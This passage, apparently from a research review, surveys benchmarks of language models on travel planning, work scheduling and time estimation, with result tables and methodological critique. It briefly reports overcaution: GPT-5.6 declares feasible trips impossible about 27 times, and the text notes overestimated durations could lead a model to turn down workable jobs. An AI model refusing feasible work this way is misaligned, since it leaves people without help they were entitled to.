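- the cost is within budget;
- the agent judges correctly whether the trip is possible;
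- visits fall within opening hours;
- the traveller can get from each event to the next on the same day.

GPT-5.6, the best of the 15 agents, passed every applicable check on 46.2% of the solvable tasks (95% confidence interval 41.9% to 50.4%). The median agent did so on 6.6%. The table lists seven of the 15 agents. Its three failure columns show the share of applicable tasks with at least one failure of each kind.

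| Agent and developer | Fully feasible | Travel time failures | Opening hours failures | Unstated needs failures | Unsolvable tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 46.2% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 53.7% | 97.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot) | 17.1% | 50.7% | 16.9% | 73.1% | 93.6% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 13.1% | 55.7% | 16.5% | 72.2% | 91.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (Moonshot) | 6.6% | 68.5% | 30.0% | 74.9% | 87.3% |
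| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 4.9% | 85.4% | 10.1% | 77.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (Alibaba) | 0.4% | 93.8% | 64.0% | 91.2% | 23.2% |
| Nova-Pro (Amazon) | 0.0% | 89.5% | 59.5% | 89.6% | 59.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely invented a booking and left out a city less often than any other agent, but most of its itineraries broke the rule on travel time.

That rule is a formula. For two events d kilometres apart on the same day, the checker requires a gap of at least this many minutes:

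min( max(45, 15 + d), 180 + 60d/700 )

The first part represents surface travel at 60 km/h plus 15 minutes, with a minimum of 45 minutes. The second represents a flight at 700 km/h plus three hours for airports. Flying is faster beyond about 180 km.

Agents could look up the required gap with a free tool. Qwen3-Next-80B did so on 95.6% of tasks, more often than any other agent, but still had the highest failure rate. It evidently could not plan a workable day from correct travel times.

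The formula also rejects some plans that people could follow. It requires a 45-minute gap even between two museums on the same square, and it counts an event with a missing time as a violation. So the share of impossible days was probably lower for every agent than the table suggests.

Choices like this also affect the other checks. A visit must last at least the attraction's minimum duration or 60 minutes, whichever is shorter. Without the 60-minute cap on this requirement, 26% of the timed visits in the reference itineraries would have failed. Nova-Pro lost credit for scheduling Hagia Sophia on a trip to Istanbul because the artificial world does not include it.

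Longer reasoning did not clearly help. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, did worse than Kimi-K2.5, but the two are different versions of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qi and colleagues ran each agent only once and could not access Anthropic's Claude models from their location.

### Why unstated needs limited the best agent

GPT-5.6 met the explicit request, the traveller's unstated needs, the list of cities and the budget on 50.7% of solvable tasks. Correcting every impossible journey, badly timed visit and invented booking would therefore have raised its score from 46.2% to at most 50.7%. The same corrections would have raised the score of Kimi-K2.5, the second-best agent, from 17.1% to at most 32.8%, so these errors mattered much more for Kimi-K2.5.

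A request might leave needs unstated by specifying elderly travellers without mentioning lifts or grab bars. But the agents had instructions to treat the type of traveller as a requirement and work out which facilities it implied, and the search results listed each hotel's amenities in full.

GPT-5.6 probably still failed so often for two reasons. The first is the number of checks. The checker looks for a suitable facility for each type of traveller, in each city and for each kind of booking. A two-city trip for a disabled photographer travelling with a pet involves three types of traveller, so hotels and attractions alone need 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 checks, and one miss fails the whole plan. The second is that the agents had a tool that gave the exact travel-time rule, but no similar tool for travellers' needs. An agent could confirm that a journey would pass before submitting a plan, but had to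 guess which facilities the checker required.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the lists of facilities themselves, partly so that a program could check them. A place needs only one item on a list to pass, so a hotel with Braille signs and no ramp would count as suitable for a disabled traveller, including one in a wheelchair. For photographers, an attraction must offer photo spots, guided photo tours or charging stations, but a photographer could still make the trip without a charging station.

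A person could therefore physically complete more of GPT-5.6's trips than the 46.2% suggests, since it passed both the opening-hours and travel-time checks on 86.3% of tasks. Which figure matters more depends on the traveller. The feasible but tiring itineraries that Chen and colleagues found show a similar gap.

### Trips that no plan can satisfy

The 267 unsolvable tasks fall into three groups of 89. In one group, the request names a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist in the required cities. In another, no direct flight serves a required route, such as a round trip from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France in Martinique. In the third, the budget is below the lowest achievable cost. An agent gets credit only if it refuses and gives the right reason.

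Most agents were much better at recognizing an impossible trip than at planning a possible one. GPT-5.6 recognized 97.0% of the unsolvable tasks, and four other agents recognized at least 87%. The weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, recognized 23.2%.

The instructions made impossible requests even easier to recognize by listing the three possible reasons for refusal and telling agents to look up a hotel or attraction by name before declaring it missing. They also ruled out connecting flights, although a real traveller to Martinique could change planes, and a useful answer would offer that instead of a refusal. The high scores show that agents can recognize three kinds of conflict they have been told to expect, which is easier than noticing an unexpected one.

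A cautious agent can also refuse too often. GPT-5.6 misjudged whether a trip was possible on 4.4% of the 800 tasks, or about 35. It got only eight of the unsolvable tasks wrong, so it called a possible trip impossible at least 27 times, on about 5% of the solvable tasks.

### Three models with no feasible itinerary

Dev, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *From Feasibility to Desirability*, report a much worse result. They collected 98 itineraries for American cities from each of three models released in 2025, and none of the 294 satisfied every hard constraint. With 98 failures in 98 attempts, each model's true feasibility rate on these tasks could still be as high as about 3.8%.

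The hard constraints were strict but not strange. Each visit had to fit within opening hours and the traveller's free time, with enough time to travel between visits. The plan had to respect a daily limit on activity and the traveller's price range, and it could not repeat an attraction. The average numbers of violations per itinerary were:

| Type of violation | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
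|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 5.98 | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| Opening hours | 1.36 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Length of visit | 1.62 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Daily time limit | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Repeated attraction | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All violations | 9.03 | 4.44 | 1.08 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored 0%, but Claude Opus 4.5's itineraries would need far less correction. Its 98 itineraries had about 106 violations in total, and each had at least one, so at least 90 had exactly one, nearly always a journey with too little time allowed. GPT-5's itineraries had nine violations on average.

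The travel times may explain part of the result. Dev and colleagues divide each city into zones and take the time between two attractions from a table. In describing the comparison, they do not include the prompts or say whether the models received this table. A model without it would have to estimate every travel time, and one gap a minute too short would make the whole itinerary infeasible. The counts don't show how late a traveller would have been.

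The paper also presents a competing product, a planning program called PLA that runs in the commercial travel app FlyEnJoy. It reports a feasibility rate of 100% for PLA and 0% for the models. PLA discards any schedule that breaks a constraint, so it cannot score below 100% on its own rules. The same is true of other route optimizers that guarantee feasibility. A fairer comparison would let the models run the same check and revise their plans. The models' errors could still be real, especially GPT-5's, but 0% is not a general estimate of how often language models produce usable itineraries.

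### Plans in a changing city

The most recent study, *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), tested nine models on 1,237 tasks in six real cities. Some tasks ask for a single journey with a deadline, such as a trip that includes a 20-minute stop and must take no more than 65 minutes in total. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on these, at 31.4%. Longer tasks include a three-day trip to Shanghai with fixed arrival and hotel times, public transport and a daily budget. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score on these, at 8.7%, and the average was 3.4%. The study did not test GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and these newer systems may do better.

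GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in *TREK* as GPT-5.6, produced fully feasible plans for 46.2% of the solvable trips in that paper but succeeded on only 2.0% of the longer tasks in *LiveGeo*. Grading may explain some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues also check whether an agent's searches support its choices, so a workable itinerary can fail for lack of evidence. Unsupported claims were the largest category of failure when conditions stayed fixed, at 37.3%, although a language model classified the failures.

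Conditions can also change after a trip is planned. Zhou and colleagues reran 149 tasks with changes such as restaurant closures, heavier traffic or worse weather. The agents' average success rate fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated events happened as well. Agents made roughly 72% to 95% of their searches in the first third of the available time, so they often missed later changes. In more than a third of the runs where an agent had seen every relevant change, it reported the changes correctly but still made the wrong decision.

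Agents do better when they are given a complete itinerary and told what has gone wrong with it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, took feasible itineraries based on *TREK* and made one flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. In one part of the study, three models edited the plans directly. DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired 84.8% of the 375 repairable itineraries, Gemini 3.8 Flash 83.7% and Qwen 3.8 Flash 73.3%. These rates are far above GPT-5.6's 46.2% for planning from scratch, probably because the untouched bookings already satisfied most of the constraints. In another 125 cases, the traveller had insisted on the unavailable hotel. Gemini and DeepSeek recognized that all 125 were impossible to repair, but Qwen recognized only 60.

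## Work schedules that exceed the available people, machines or time

Unlike an itinerary for one group of travellers, a work schedule covers many people or machines at once, so an entry that is right for one job can still clash with another job that needs the same person or machine at the same time. Most research on language models and work schedules uses three standard problems: job-shop scheduling, project scheduling with limited resources, and nurse rostering.

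### Three scheduling problems

In **job-shop scheduling**, each job is a fixed sequence of steps. Every step needs a particular machine for a set time, and a machine can handle only one step at a time. Suppose that a workshop has one saw and one sander. A table needs three hours on the saw and then two on the sander, while a chair needs two hours on the saw and then four on the sander. This invented schedule looks reasonable:

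| Job | Saw | Sander |
|---|---|---|
| Table | hours 0 to 3 | hours 3 to 5 |
| Chair | hours 2 to 4 | hours 5 to 9 |

Both jobs have the right steps, order and durations, but the saw would have to cut the table and the chair at the same time between hours 2 and 3. Moving the chair's sawing to hours 3 to 5 makes the schedule feasible, and the work still ends at hour 9. Sawing the chair first would reduce the total time, which researchers call the makespan, to 8 hours. Running all four steps one after another is also feasible, but takes 11 hours.

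Project scheduling involves tasks that depend on one another and draw on shared resources. Suppose a firm has three builders. Plastering a hall takes two builders two days, painting it afterwards takes one builder one day, and wiring the kitchen takes two builders three days. If the plastering and the wiring both start on day 1, the schedule needs four builders on days 1 and 2, one more than the firm has. If the wiring starts on day 3 instead, alongside the painting, the schedule never needs more than three.

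Jain and Wetter (2025), in *R-ConstraintBench*, write the limit as a condition on every resource r at every moment t:

(sum of q_ir over all tasks i in progress at time t) ≤ c_r(t)

Here q_ir is the amount of resource r that task i needs, and c_r(t) is the amount available. On day 1 of the faulty schedule, the left side is 2 + 2 = 4 and the right side is 3. In single-mode problems, each task has one duration and one set of needs. In multi-mode problems, a task can be done in more than one way, such as wiring the kitchen with two builders in three days or one builder in six.

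**Nurse rostering** assigns staff to shifts under rules about cover, rest and skills. Suppose a ward needs one nurse by day and another by night, and its only nurses are Ana and Ben. If Ana has Tuesday off, Ben would have to work both Tuesday shifts, so no roster is feasible. Hospitals differ on whether a day off is a hard constraint. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes a hospital that mostly treats requested shifts as hard constraints. The hospital also forbids certain pairs of nurses from working together, but only prefers to pair a novice with a mentor.

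### SCHEDBench

In August 2026, Sharma and Sharma tested 13 models on the 1,132 problems in *SCHEDBench*. The problems come from established research collections, and a program turned them into prose using templates. The instructions prohibited tools, solvers, code and explanations, so each answer had to begin with the first line of the schedule. Another program checked every schedule against the problem's hard constraints.

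GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, had the highest feasibility rate, at 55.9%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with 29.5%, and the average was 15.2%. GPT-5.4, only a month older than GPT-5.5, came last with 3.7%. The large difference between these successive versions may reflect how much each model reasons by default before answering. Sharma and Sharma used default settings and did not report how much each model reasoned.

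| Type of problem (number) | GPT-5.5, easy | GPT-5.5, medium | GPT-5.5, hard | Average of 13 models, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop (262) | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 14.5% |
| Multi-mode projects (300) | 82.0% | 57.0% | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| Single-mode projects (400) | 57.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| One-week nurse rosters (80) | 100% | 85.2% | 88.5% | 29.2% |
| Four-week nurse rosters (69) | 97.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 63.1% |
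| University timetables (21) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Nine of the 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Llama 3.3, scored exactly 66.7% on the medium four-week rosters. Because models of such different strength got the same score, the cause may be the problems or the checker rather than the models' scheduling ability.

### Feasible but wasteful schedules

GPT-5.5 solved every hard job-shop problem but only 4% of the hard single-mode project problems, partly because "hard" means different things in the two collections. A job-shop problem is hard when its shortest schedule is difficult for solvers to find or prove optimal. Finding any feasible schedule is easy because these problems have no deadlines. A model can schedule the steps in order, one at a time, and add up the durations.

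The hard project problems are the largest ones, with about 90 or 120 tasks. Running one task at a time would respect the resource limits here too, but the model would first have to find an order in which every task follows the tasks it depends on. This is harder to read off the text than in job-shop problems, which list each job's steps in order, because the dependencies are spread over many sentences. If the model lets tasks overlap to save time, it also has to keep running totals for four resources.

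The gap from the best known solution gives a way to look for wasteful schedules. For a makespan z and a best known makespan z*,

gap = (z − z*) / z* × 100%

One of the job-shop problems has ten jobs, five machines and a best makespan of 590 hours. Its steps add up to 2,507 hours, so running them one after another gives a gap of 325%. Each machine's work must fit within the best makespan, so with m machines the total work is at most m times that makespan, and the gap from this method is at most (m − 1) × 100%. This limit is 400% for five machines and 9,900% for the largest job-shop problems, which have 100 machines.

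GPT-5.5's feasible schedules had a median gap of 10.5% from the best known solutions and a mean gap of 740.6%, so most were close to the best known solution and a minority were extremely wasteful. The low median does not show that the job-shop schedules were efficient. They made up only about 257 of the 633 feasible schedules, so all of them could have been wasteful without raising the median much.

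Sharma and Sharma do not break the gaps down by type of problem. The four-week rosters also have large gaps, measured in penalty points rather than hours. GPT-5.4 mini produced 49 feasible schedules with a mean gap of 1,372%, and 46 of them were four-week rosters. If GPT-5.5's 44 feasible four-week rosters were equally poor, they would account for only about 95 of the 740.6 percentage points in its mean gap. Much of the rest probably comes from job-shop schedules, which have the most room for waste.

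Results from Qwen3.5-27B, the smallest Qwen model, also suggest that feasible job-shop schedules can be wasteful. On a set of 470 problems, its median gap was 12.5% with one version of the text and 215.7% with another. Job-shop schedules and four-week rosters made up 87 of its 187 feasible schedules (47%) with the first version and 96 of 163 (59%) with the second. If those two groups were wasteful, the median would jump like this once they made up more than half of the total. GPT-5.5's perfect score on hard job-shop problems is therefore good evidence that it can avoid clashes, but not that a factory would want to use its schedules.

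Models do not always waste time in this way. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six models a large allowance for reasoning and 20 problems of each type. On average, 76.7% of the job-shop schedules were feasible, and the median gap from the optimum was only 1.32%. In *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion model on 30,000 job-shop examples. A diffusion model can fill in and revise any part of a schedule instead of writing it from left to right. This one found the shortest schedule for 80.2% of new problems, more often than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which had the special training.

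Tso and colleagues also found that scores varied widely by type of problem. The six models averaged 70.8% on shift scheduling, 8.3% on project planning and 0.8% on crew assignment, where workers' hours must satisfy rules on cover, qualifications and balanced workloads. GPT-5.2-pro scored 95% on job-shop problems and 5% on project planning.

Most of the project violations were labeled "duration too short", and they occurred in nearly every problem with every model. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstood how durations work. An error this uniform could instead come from a difference in how days are counted. If a three-day task starts on day 1, a person might say it finishes on day 3, but a program that subtracts the start from the finish gets two days. If that is the cause, some of these schedules may have been workable, and the 8.3% figure understates how well the models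 can plan a project.

### Rewording and reordering the same problem

The results in the table come from problems whose text a program varied by shuffling the order of the constraints, adding a theme such as film production or logistics, and choosing among different wordings. Sharma and Sharma compared the varied texts with plain versions of the same 470 problems. Two people checked a sample of 100 varied texts against the original data and found no errors.

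GPT-5.5's feasibility rate fell from 84.0% on the plain versions to 61.5% on the varied ones, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's fell from 52.1% to 37.2%. The average fell from 26.1% to 21.5%, although a few of the weakest models improved slightly. GPT-5.5's losses were concentrated in the project problems:

| Type of problem | GPT-5.5, plain text | GPT-5.5, varied text |
|---|---|---|
| Job-shop | 98.0% | 98.0% |
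| Multi-mode projects | 89.0% | 53.0% |
| Single-mode projects | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| One-week nurse rosters | 100% | 91.2% |
| Four-week nurse rosters | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| University timetables | 4.8% | 4.8% |

GPT-5.5 successfully scheduled 82% of the single-mode projects when they were described in plain text, so the underlying problems were mostly within its ability. Its poor results on projects came when the same dependencies appeared in a different order and in varied sentences. The job-shop score did not change, probably because the varied text still gives each job's steps in sequence.

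Sharma and Sharma applied each change separately to find out which one mattered. For each problem, they measured how much the change affected the violation rate, which is the number of violations divided by the number of assignments in the schedule. The particular shuffle, theme or wording that the program picked could also affect a model's results, so they produced three random versions of 150 problems for each kind of change and measured how much the violation rate differed between them. They counted an effect as real only if the median difference from the plain text was larger than this random variation, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero.

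Reordering passed this test for Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4. For Llama 4 Maverick, the median change was 0.116, compared with random variation of 0.075. Rewording passed only for Llama 4 Maverick, and changing the theme passed for none.

The test compares the effect of shuffling the original order with the difference between one shuffle and another. A model that gave a different schedule for every order would fail despite being highly sensitive to order, because the random variation would be as large as the effect. A model passes only if leaving the original order makes more difference than switching between random orders. The measure also counts a problem that became easier the same as one that became harder.

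The median effect on GPT-5.5 was zero for each of the three changes. This is consistent with its large drop on project problems, because a median stays at zero as long as more than half of the problems are unaffected. These figures cannot show whether one change caused the drop or all three were needed.

### When models write code

A solver cannot break a constraint that its program states correctly, so Sharma and Sharma also asked nine of the models, not including GPT-5.5, to write code that would produce the schedule. They ran the code on the 470 varied problems.

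| Model | Schedule written directly | Schedule produced by code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.7% | 14.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.2% | 0.6% |

Feasibility rose for three models and fell for six, so the average rose only from 16.5% to 17.4%. GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% on job-shop problems but stayed at 0% on the one-week nurse rosters. The median gap across all its feasible schedules was 3.2%. Job-shop problems are easy to translate into code because they have only a few kinds of rule, all standard. A roster has many kinds, and a single mistake in the translation can make the result unusable.

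In *ASTOR*, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 15 nurse-rostering problems. When the model wrote the rosters directly, 13 of the 15 attempts either broke a hard constraint or produced no roster. When it wrote code for a solver, all 15 rosters met every hard constraint. Nine of these were optimal, and the other six were within two penalty points of the optimum. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

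### Adding constraints one at a time

Jain and Wetter designed *R-ConstraintBench*, published in August 2025, to show how failure grows with the number of constraints. It has 200 levels with ten problems each. Each problem at level k has k rules of the form "A must finish before B starts", none of which follows from the others. A solver confirmed that every problem has a feasible schedule.

The second version of the test adds earliest start times, deadlines, periods when a resource is unavailable, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. The third puts the same kinds of constraint into a story about moving a data centre, in which crews shut down, unrack, transport, install and test each server rack. The score is an average of the feasibility rates, weighted so that level 200 counts 200 times as much as level 1. The table shows six of the nine models, with scores out of 1.

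| Model | Order of tasks only | With the other constraints | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
| o3 | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
| Grok 4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.483 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.899 | 0.289 | 0.282 |
| o4-mini | 0.608 | 0.259 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.333 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that models fail because different kinds of constraint interact, rather than because the chains of tasks are long. That fits the results for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well until the other constraints appeared, but not those for GPT-5 and o3, whose scores hardly changed until the problem became a data-centre move. GPT-5 and o3, the strongest models, most often broke the simplest rule, which was to put tasks in the right order. Such mistakes made up 93.7% of o3's errors and 68.4% of GPT-5's, while nearly half of the errors from Grok 4 and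 Gemini 2.5 Pro were overlaps between tasks that had to be kept apart.

The researchers also report the first level at which fewer than seven of a model's ten schedules were feasible. On the data-centre problems this was level 95 for GPT-5, 61 for Grok 4, 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for o3. These numbers are imprecise because a model can fall below seven by chance. A model with a constant 90% chance of success would score below seven on about 1.3% of levels, which gives it a 92% chance of doing so at least once over 200 levels. The weighted scores are more reliable because they use every level.

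One of the failed schedules appears in full. It contains these two lines, among others:

- Task 6 runs from time 12 to time 18 and uses Resource 1.
- Task 2 runs from time 14 to time 19 and uses Resource 1.

Resource 1 can handle only one task at a time, but the schedule assigned it two at once from time 14 to time 18. The checker reported this as four violations, one for each unit of time. Nothing in the request required Resource 1 for Task 6. The model added that requirement, and without it the resource would not have been double-booked. The schedule would still have been infeasible, because four pairs of tasks overlapped despite instructions in the request to keep them apart. The model also gave the total duration as 23, although its last task ended at 27.

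### Conditions that must hold over time

Some rules concern the whole course of a plan. A ward might need a senior nurse present at all times, or require nurses to complete training before their first night shift. A checker cannot test such rules by looking only at the final state or at a single shift.

Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, published in October 2025, built planning problems with five kinds of rule:

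- a condition must always hold;
- it must hold at some point;
- it may hold during at most one unbroken stretch;
- if it holds, another condition must have held earlier;
- if it holds, another condition must hold then or later.

In one problem, an agent in a grid of rooms has to reach a red ball. Without extra rules, this takes four actions. Under the extra rules, a green door must always stay locked, the agent must visit room 1 at some point, and a purple box must be in room 3 at that time or later. With these rules, the shortest plan takes 14 actions. DeepSeek R1 wrote a plan that ignored the rule about the box. Checking only whether the agent reached the ball would not have caught this.

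The researchers asked nine models for the shortest possible plan in problems with up to ten rules. On a set of block-stacking problems, o3 found a shortest plan in 76% of cases with one rule, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so o3's true success rate with ten rules could be as high as about 10%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, produced a valid plan of any length for only 16% of the block-stacking problems with one rule.

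o3's figures are not feasibility rates, because a plan that obeyed every rule but took one step too many counted as a failure. The decline still involves more than wasted steps. With ten rules, most of the models failed to produce a valid plan of any length for most problems. Mantenoglou and colleagues chose each rule so that it would invalidate the shortest plan for the original problem, which means that plans tended to get longer as rules were added. The results therefore can't separate the difficulty of remembering ten rules from the difficulty of writing a longer plan.

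## Wrong estimates of how long work will take

The scheduling problems in the previous section include how long every task takes. Someone planning a house move or a software project rarely has those figures, so a model has to estimate them. The schedule can meet every limit in the request and still fail because one task takes twice as long as the model estimated.

### Three questions about time

An estimate may concern the time that a person needs or the time that the model itself needs. A model may also have to judge how much time has already passed, for instance when a user returns to a conversation after a month. It has different information for each question:

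| Question | Information the model has | Information it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| How long will a person need? | Text in which people say how long similar work took | The skill of this person and the details of this job |
| How long will the model need? | The request and the steps it seems to involve | Its own speed and the delays of its tools |
| How much time has passed? | Any dates or clock readings in the conversation | A running clock |

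A model can't work out from its text how long the writing took, because the same text can be generated at different speeds. In an example from *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer chip, and the text could be identical in all three cases.

### When a wrong estimate makes a plan infeasible

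Suppose a plan allows g hours for a task, the model estimates e hours, and the task really takes d hours. A checker that relies on the estimate accepts the plan if e ≤ g, but people can carry it out only if d ≤ g. If e and d are both at most g or both greater than g, an error in the estimate does not change the checker's verdict.

For example, painters might have 16 working hours over a weekend to repaint a hall. If the job takes 10 hours, an estimate of 5 is badly wrong but the plan still works. An estimate of 15 hours for an 18-hour job is much more accurate, but it makes an impossible plan look possible, as the false driving time did in the first section. A model that overestimates the 10-hour job at 20 hours could turn down work that the painters could easily finish.

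Overestimates usually waste time without making a plan infeasible, but they can break a limit on how long something may wait. Suppose a crew must pour concrete within 90 minutes of finishing the mixing. A plan starts the mixing at 8:00, allows 50 minutes for it and schedules the pouring for 10:00. If the mixing takes only 10 minutes, the concrete waits for 110 minutes and the crew has to throw it away.

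### Estimates of human work

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro how many minutes an expert would need for various computing tasks. Each prompt described the task and included reference points for calibration. The researchers compared the answers with human times for two collections of tasks. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, which people first solved in anything from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems, which people have sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours.

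On Cybench, both models ranked the tasks by length in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. This may be partly because their estimates were compared with the time of the first team to solve each competition puzzle, which is likely to be faster than a typical expert. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates fell within too narrow a range and differed little among the longer tasks.

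Liu and colleagues got better predictions without asking a model for an estimate at all. Their method starts from a record of which models solved which tasks. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets the probability of success to

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A task that only the ablest models solve gets a high b. Using tasks with known human times h, the researchers then fitted a straight line between b and log h, in which each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. The line put 92.3% of the Cybench tasks between half and double the recorded time. This doesn't help anyone schedule the plastering of a hall, since it requires many models to have attempted the task. But it does suggest that the information needed for a good estimate of human time was there, and that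 GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made poor use of it.

Underestimates are the greater danger for a deadline, but these tests give little evidence of them. Estimates that fall in a narrow range may be too low for the longest tasks even if they are too high for short ones, which would be the worst pattern for a project plan. Underestimates are clearer in the travel tests, where models often left too little time for a journey. Neither collection covers building work, nursing or household jobs, so the tendency to overestimate the time needed for hacking puzzles may not apply to them.

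### Estimates of a model's own short tasks

In April 2026, Garikaparthi published a test of how well models estimate their own working time. The 68 tasks included writing a trivial program, summarizing text and solving logic puzzles, and took between 1 and 90 seconds. Each model estimated how many seconds a task would take it, then did the task.

Garikaparthi also tested whether models could tell which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, so the main test used 26 harder pairs. In 11 of these, which the paper calls counter-intuitive, the task labeled as more difficult took less time. For example, a programming task labeled "hard" took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labeled "medium" took 10.1.

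| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time | Correct on all 26 pairs | Correct on the 11 counter-intuitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 | 46% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 | 58% | 6 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 46% | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 54% | 5 |

The paper's summary reports that estimates overshot the actual time by four to seven times, which is true only of the two OpenAI models. The two small open models more often underestimated how long work would take. OLMo3-7B's estimates were slightly too long for trivial tasks but only 0.39 times the actual duration for very hard ones.

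Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judged duration by apparent difficulty, because it answered only two of 11 pairs correctly. That is plausible, but 11 pairs is a small sample. A model guessing at random would do this badly 3.3% of the time, and if four models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would is about 12%. The other three models scored close to half, as expected from guessing. The differences in duration within these pairs were also too small to matter in most plans. The near-perfect results on random pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other, are more relevant to scheduling. They suggest that models can often rank tasks whose durations differ substantially, even when their estimates in seconds are far off.

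### Forecasts by coding agents

A later project, AgentTime, tested agents on work that takes minutes or hours, which is more likely to need a schedule than work that takes seconds. The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model write files, run commands and see the results.

The forum post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reported the project's first results. In one experiment, agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Both models estimated around an hour and a half for most of the programs, and Claude Opus 4.8's average was close because its work happened to take about that long. On a wider set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 overestimated by a factor of about three and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about seven. The errors were largest on short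 tasks.

The full study followed in October 2026. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, used 222 tasks from 18 existing tests, including exam questions, web research, slide editing and AI research. They asked for each forecast in one session and measured the work in another, so that the forecast could not influence how long the agent worked. Their measure of a typical miss is the geometric mean, over all tasks, of

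max(forecast / runtime, runtime / forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of half or double the runtime scores 2. The geometric mean of forecast / runtime instead measures average bias, because a forecast of half the runtime and one of double cancel out.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
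| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× | about 3× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× | 1.4× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× | 1.3× |

Sol mostly overestimated, so dividing its forecasts by three could remove much of the error. A similar correction would do little for Astra or Fable 5.1, whose errors went both ways. Around a third of their forecasts were not too high, and many of these must have been serious underestimates, because the misses were large but the bias was small. An agent that slightly overestimates on average can therefore still finish a report hours later than it forecast.

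Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also measured whether forecasts grow with the length of the task. They fitted the line

log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime)

A slope β of 1 means a task ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and a slope of 0 means every task gets the same forecast. The slope was 0.89 for Sol and Fable 5.1 and 1.12 for Astra. In the earlier experiment on rebuilding programs, it was only 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. At a slope of 0.24, a task ten times as long gets a forecast 1.7 times as long.

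Differences in the tasks may account for part of the newer models' apparent improvement. The earlier tasks were all of one kind and covered a narrower range of runtimes, so chance variation between runs would flatten the slope more. The choice of tasks may also explain why Sol's overestimate fell from sevenfold in the forum post to threefold in the paper. The post used 60 graduate-level science questions from one collection, and the paper used only 28. Agents answer such questions quickly, and short tasks produced the largest overestimates.

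### Why estimates follow human timescales

The usual explanation for these overestimates is that models' training text contains many accounts of how long people took to fix a fault or build a website, but much less about how quickly the model itself can do the same work. A model that answers with a human duration will overestimate its own time whenever it works faster than a person.

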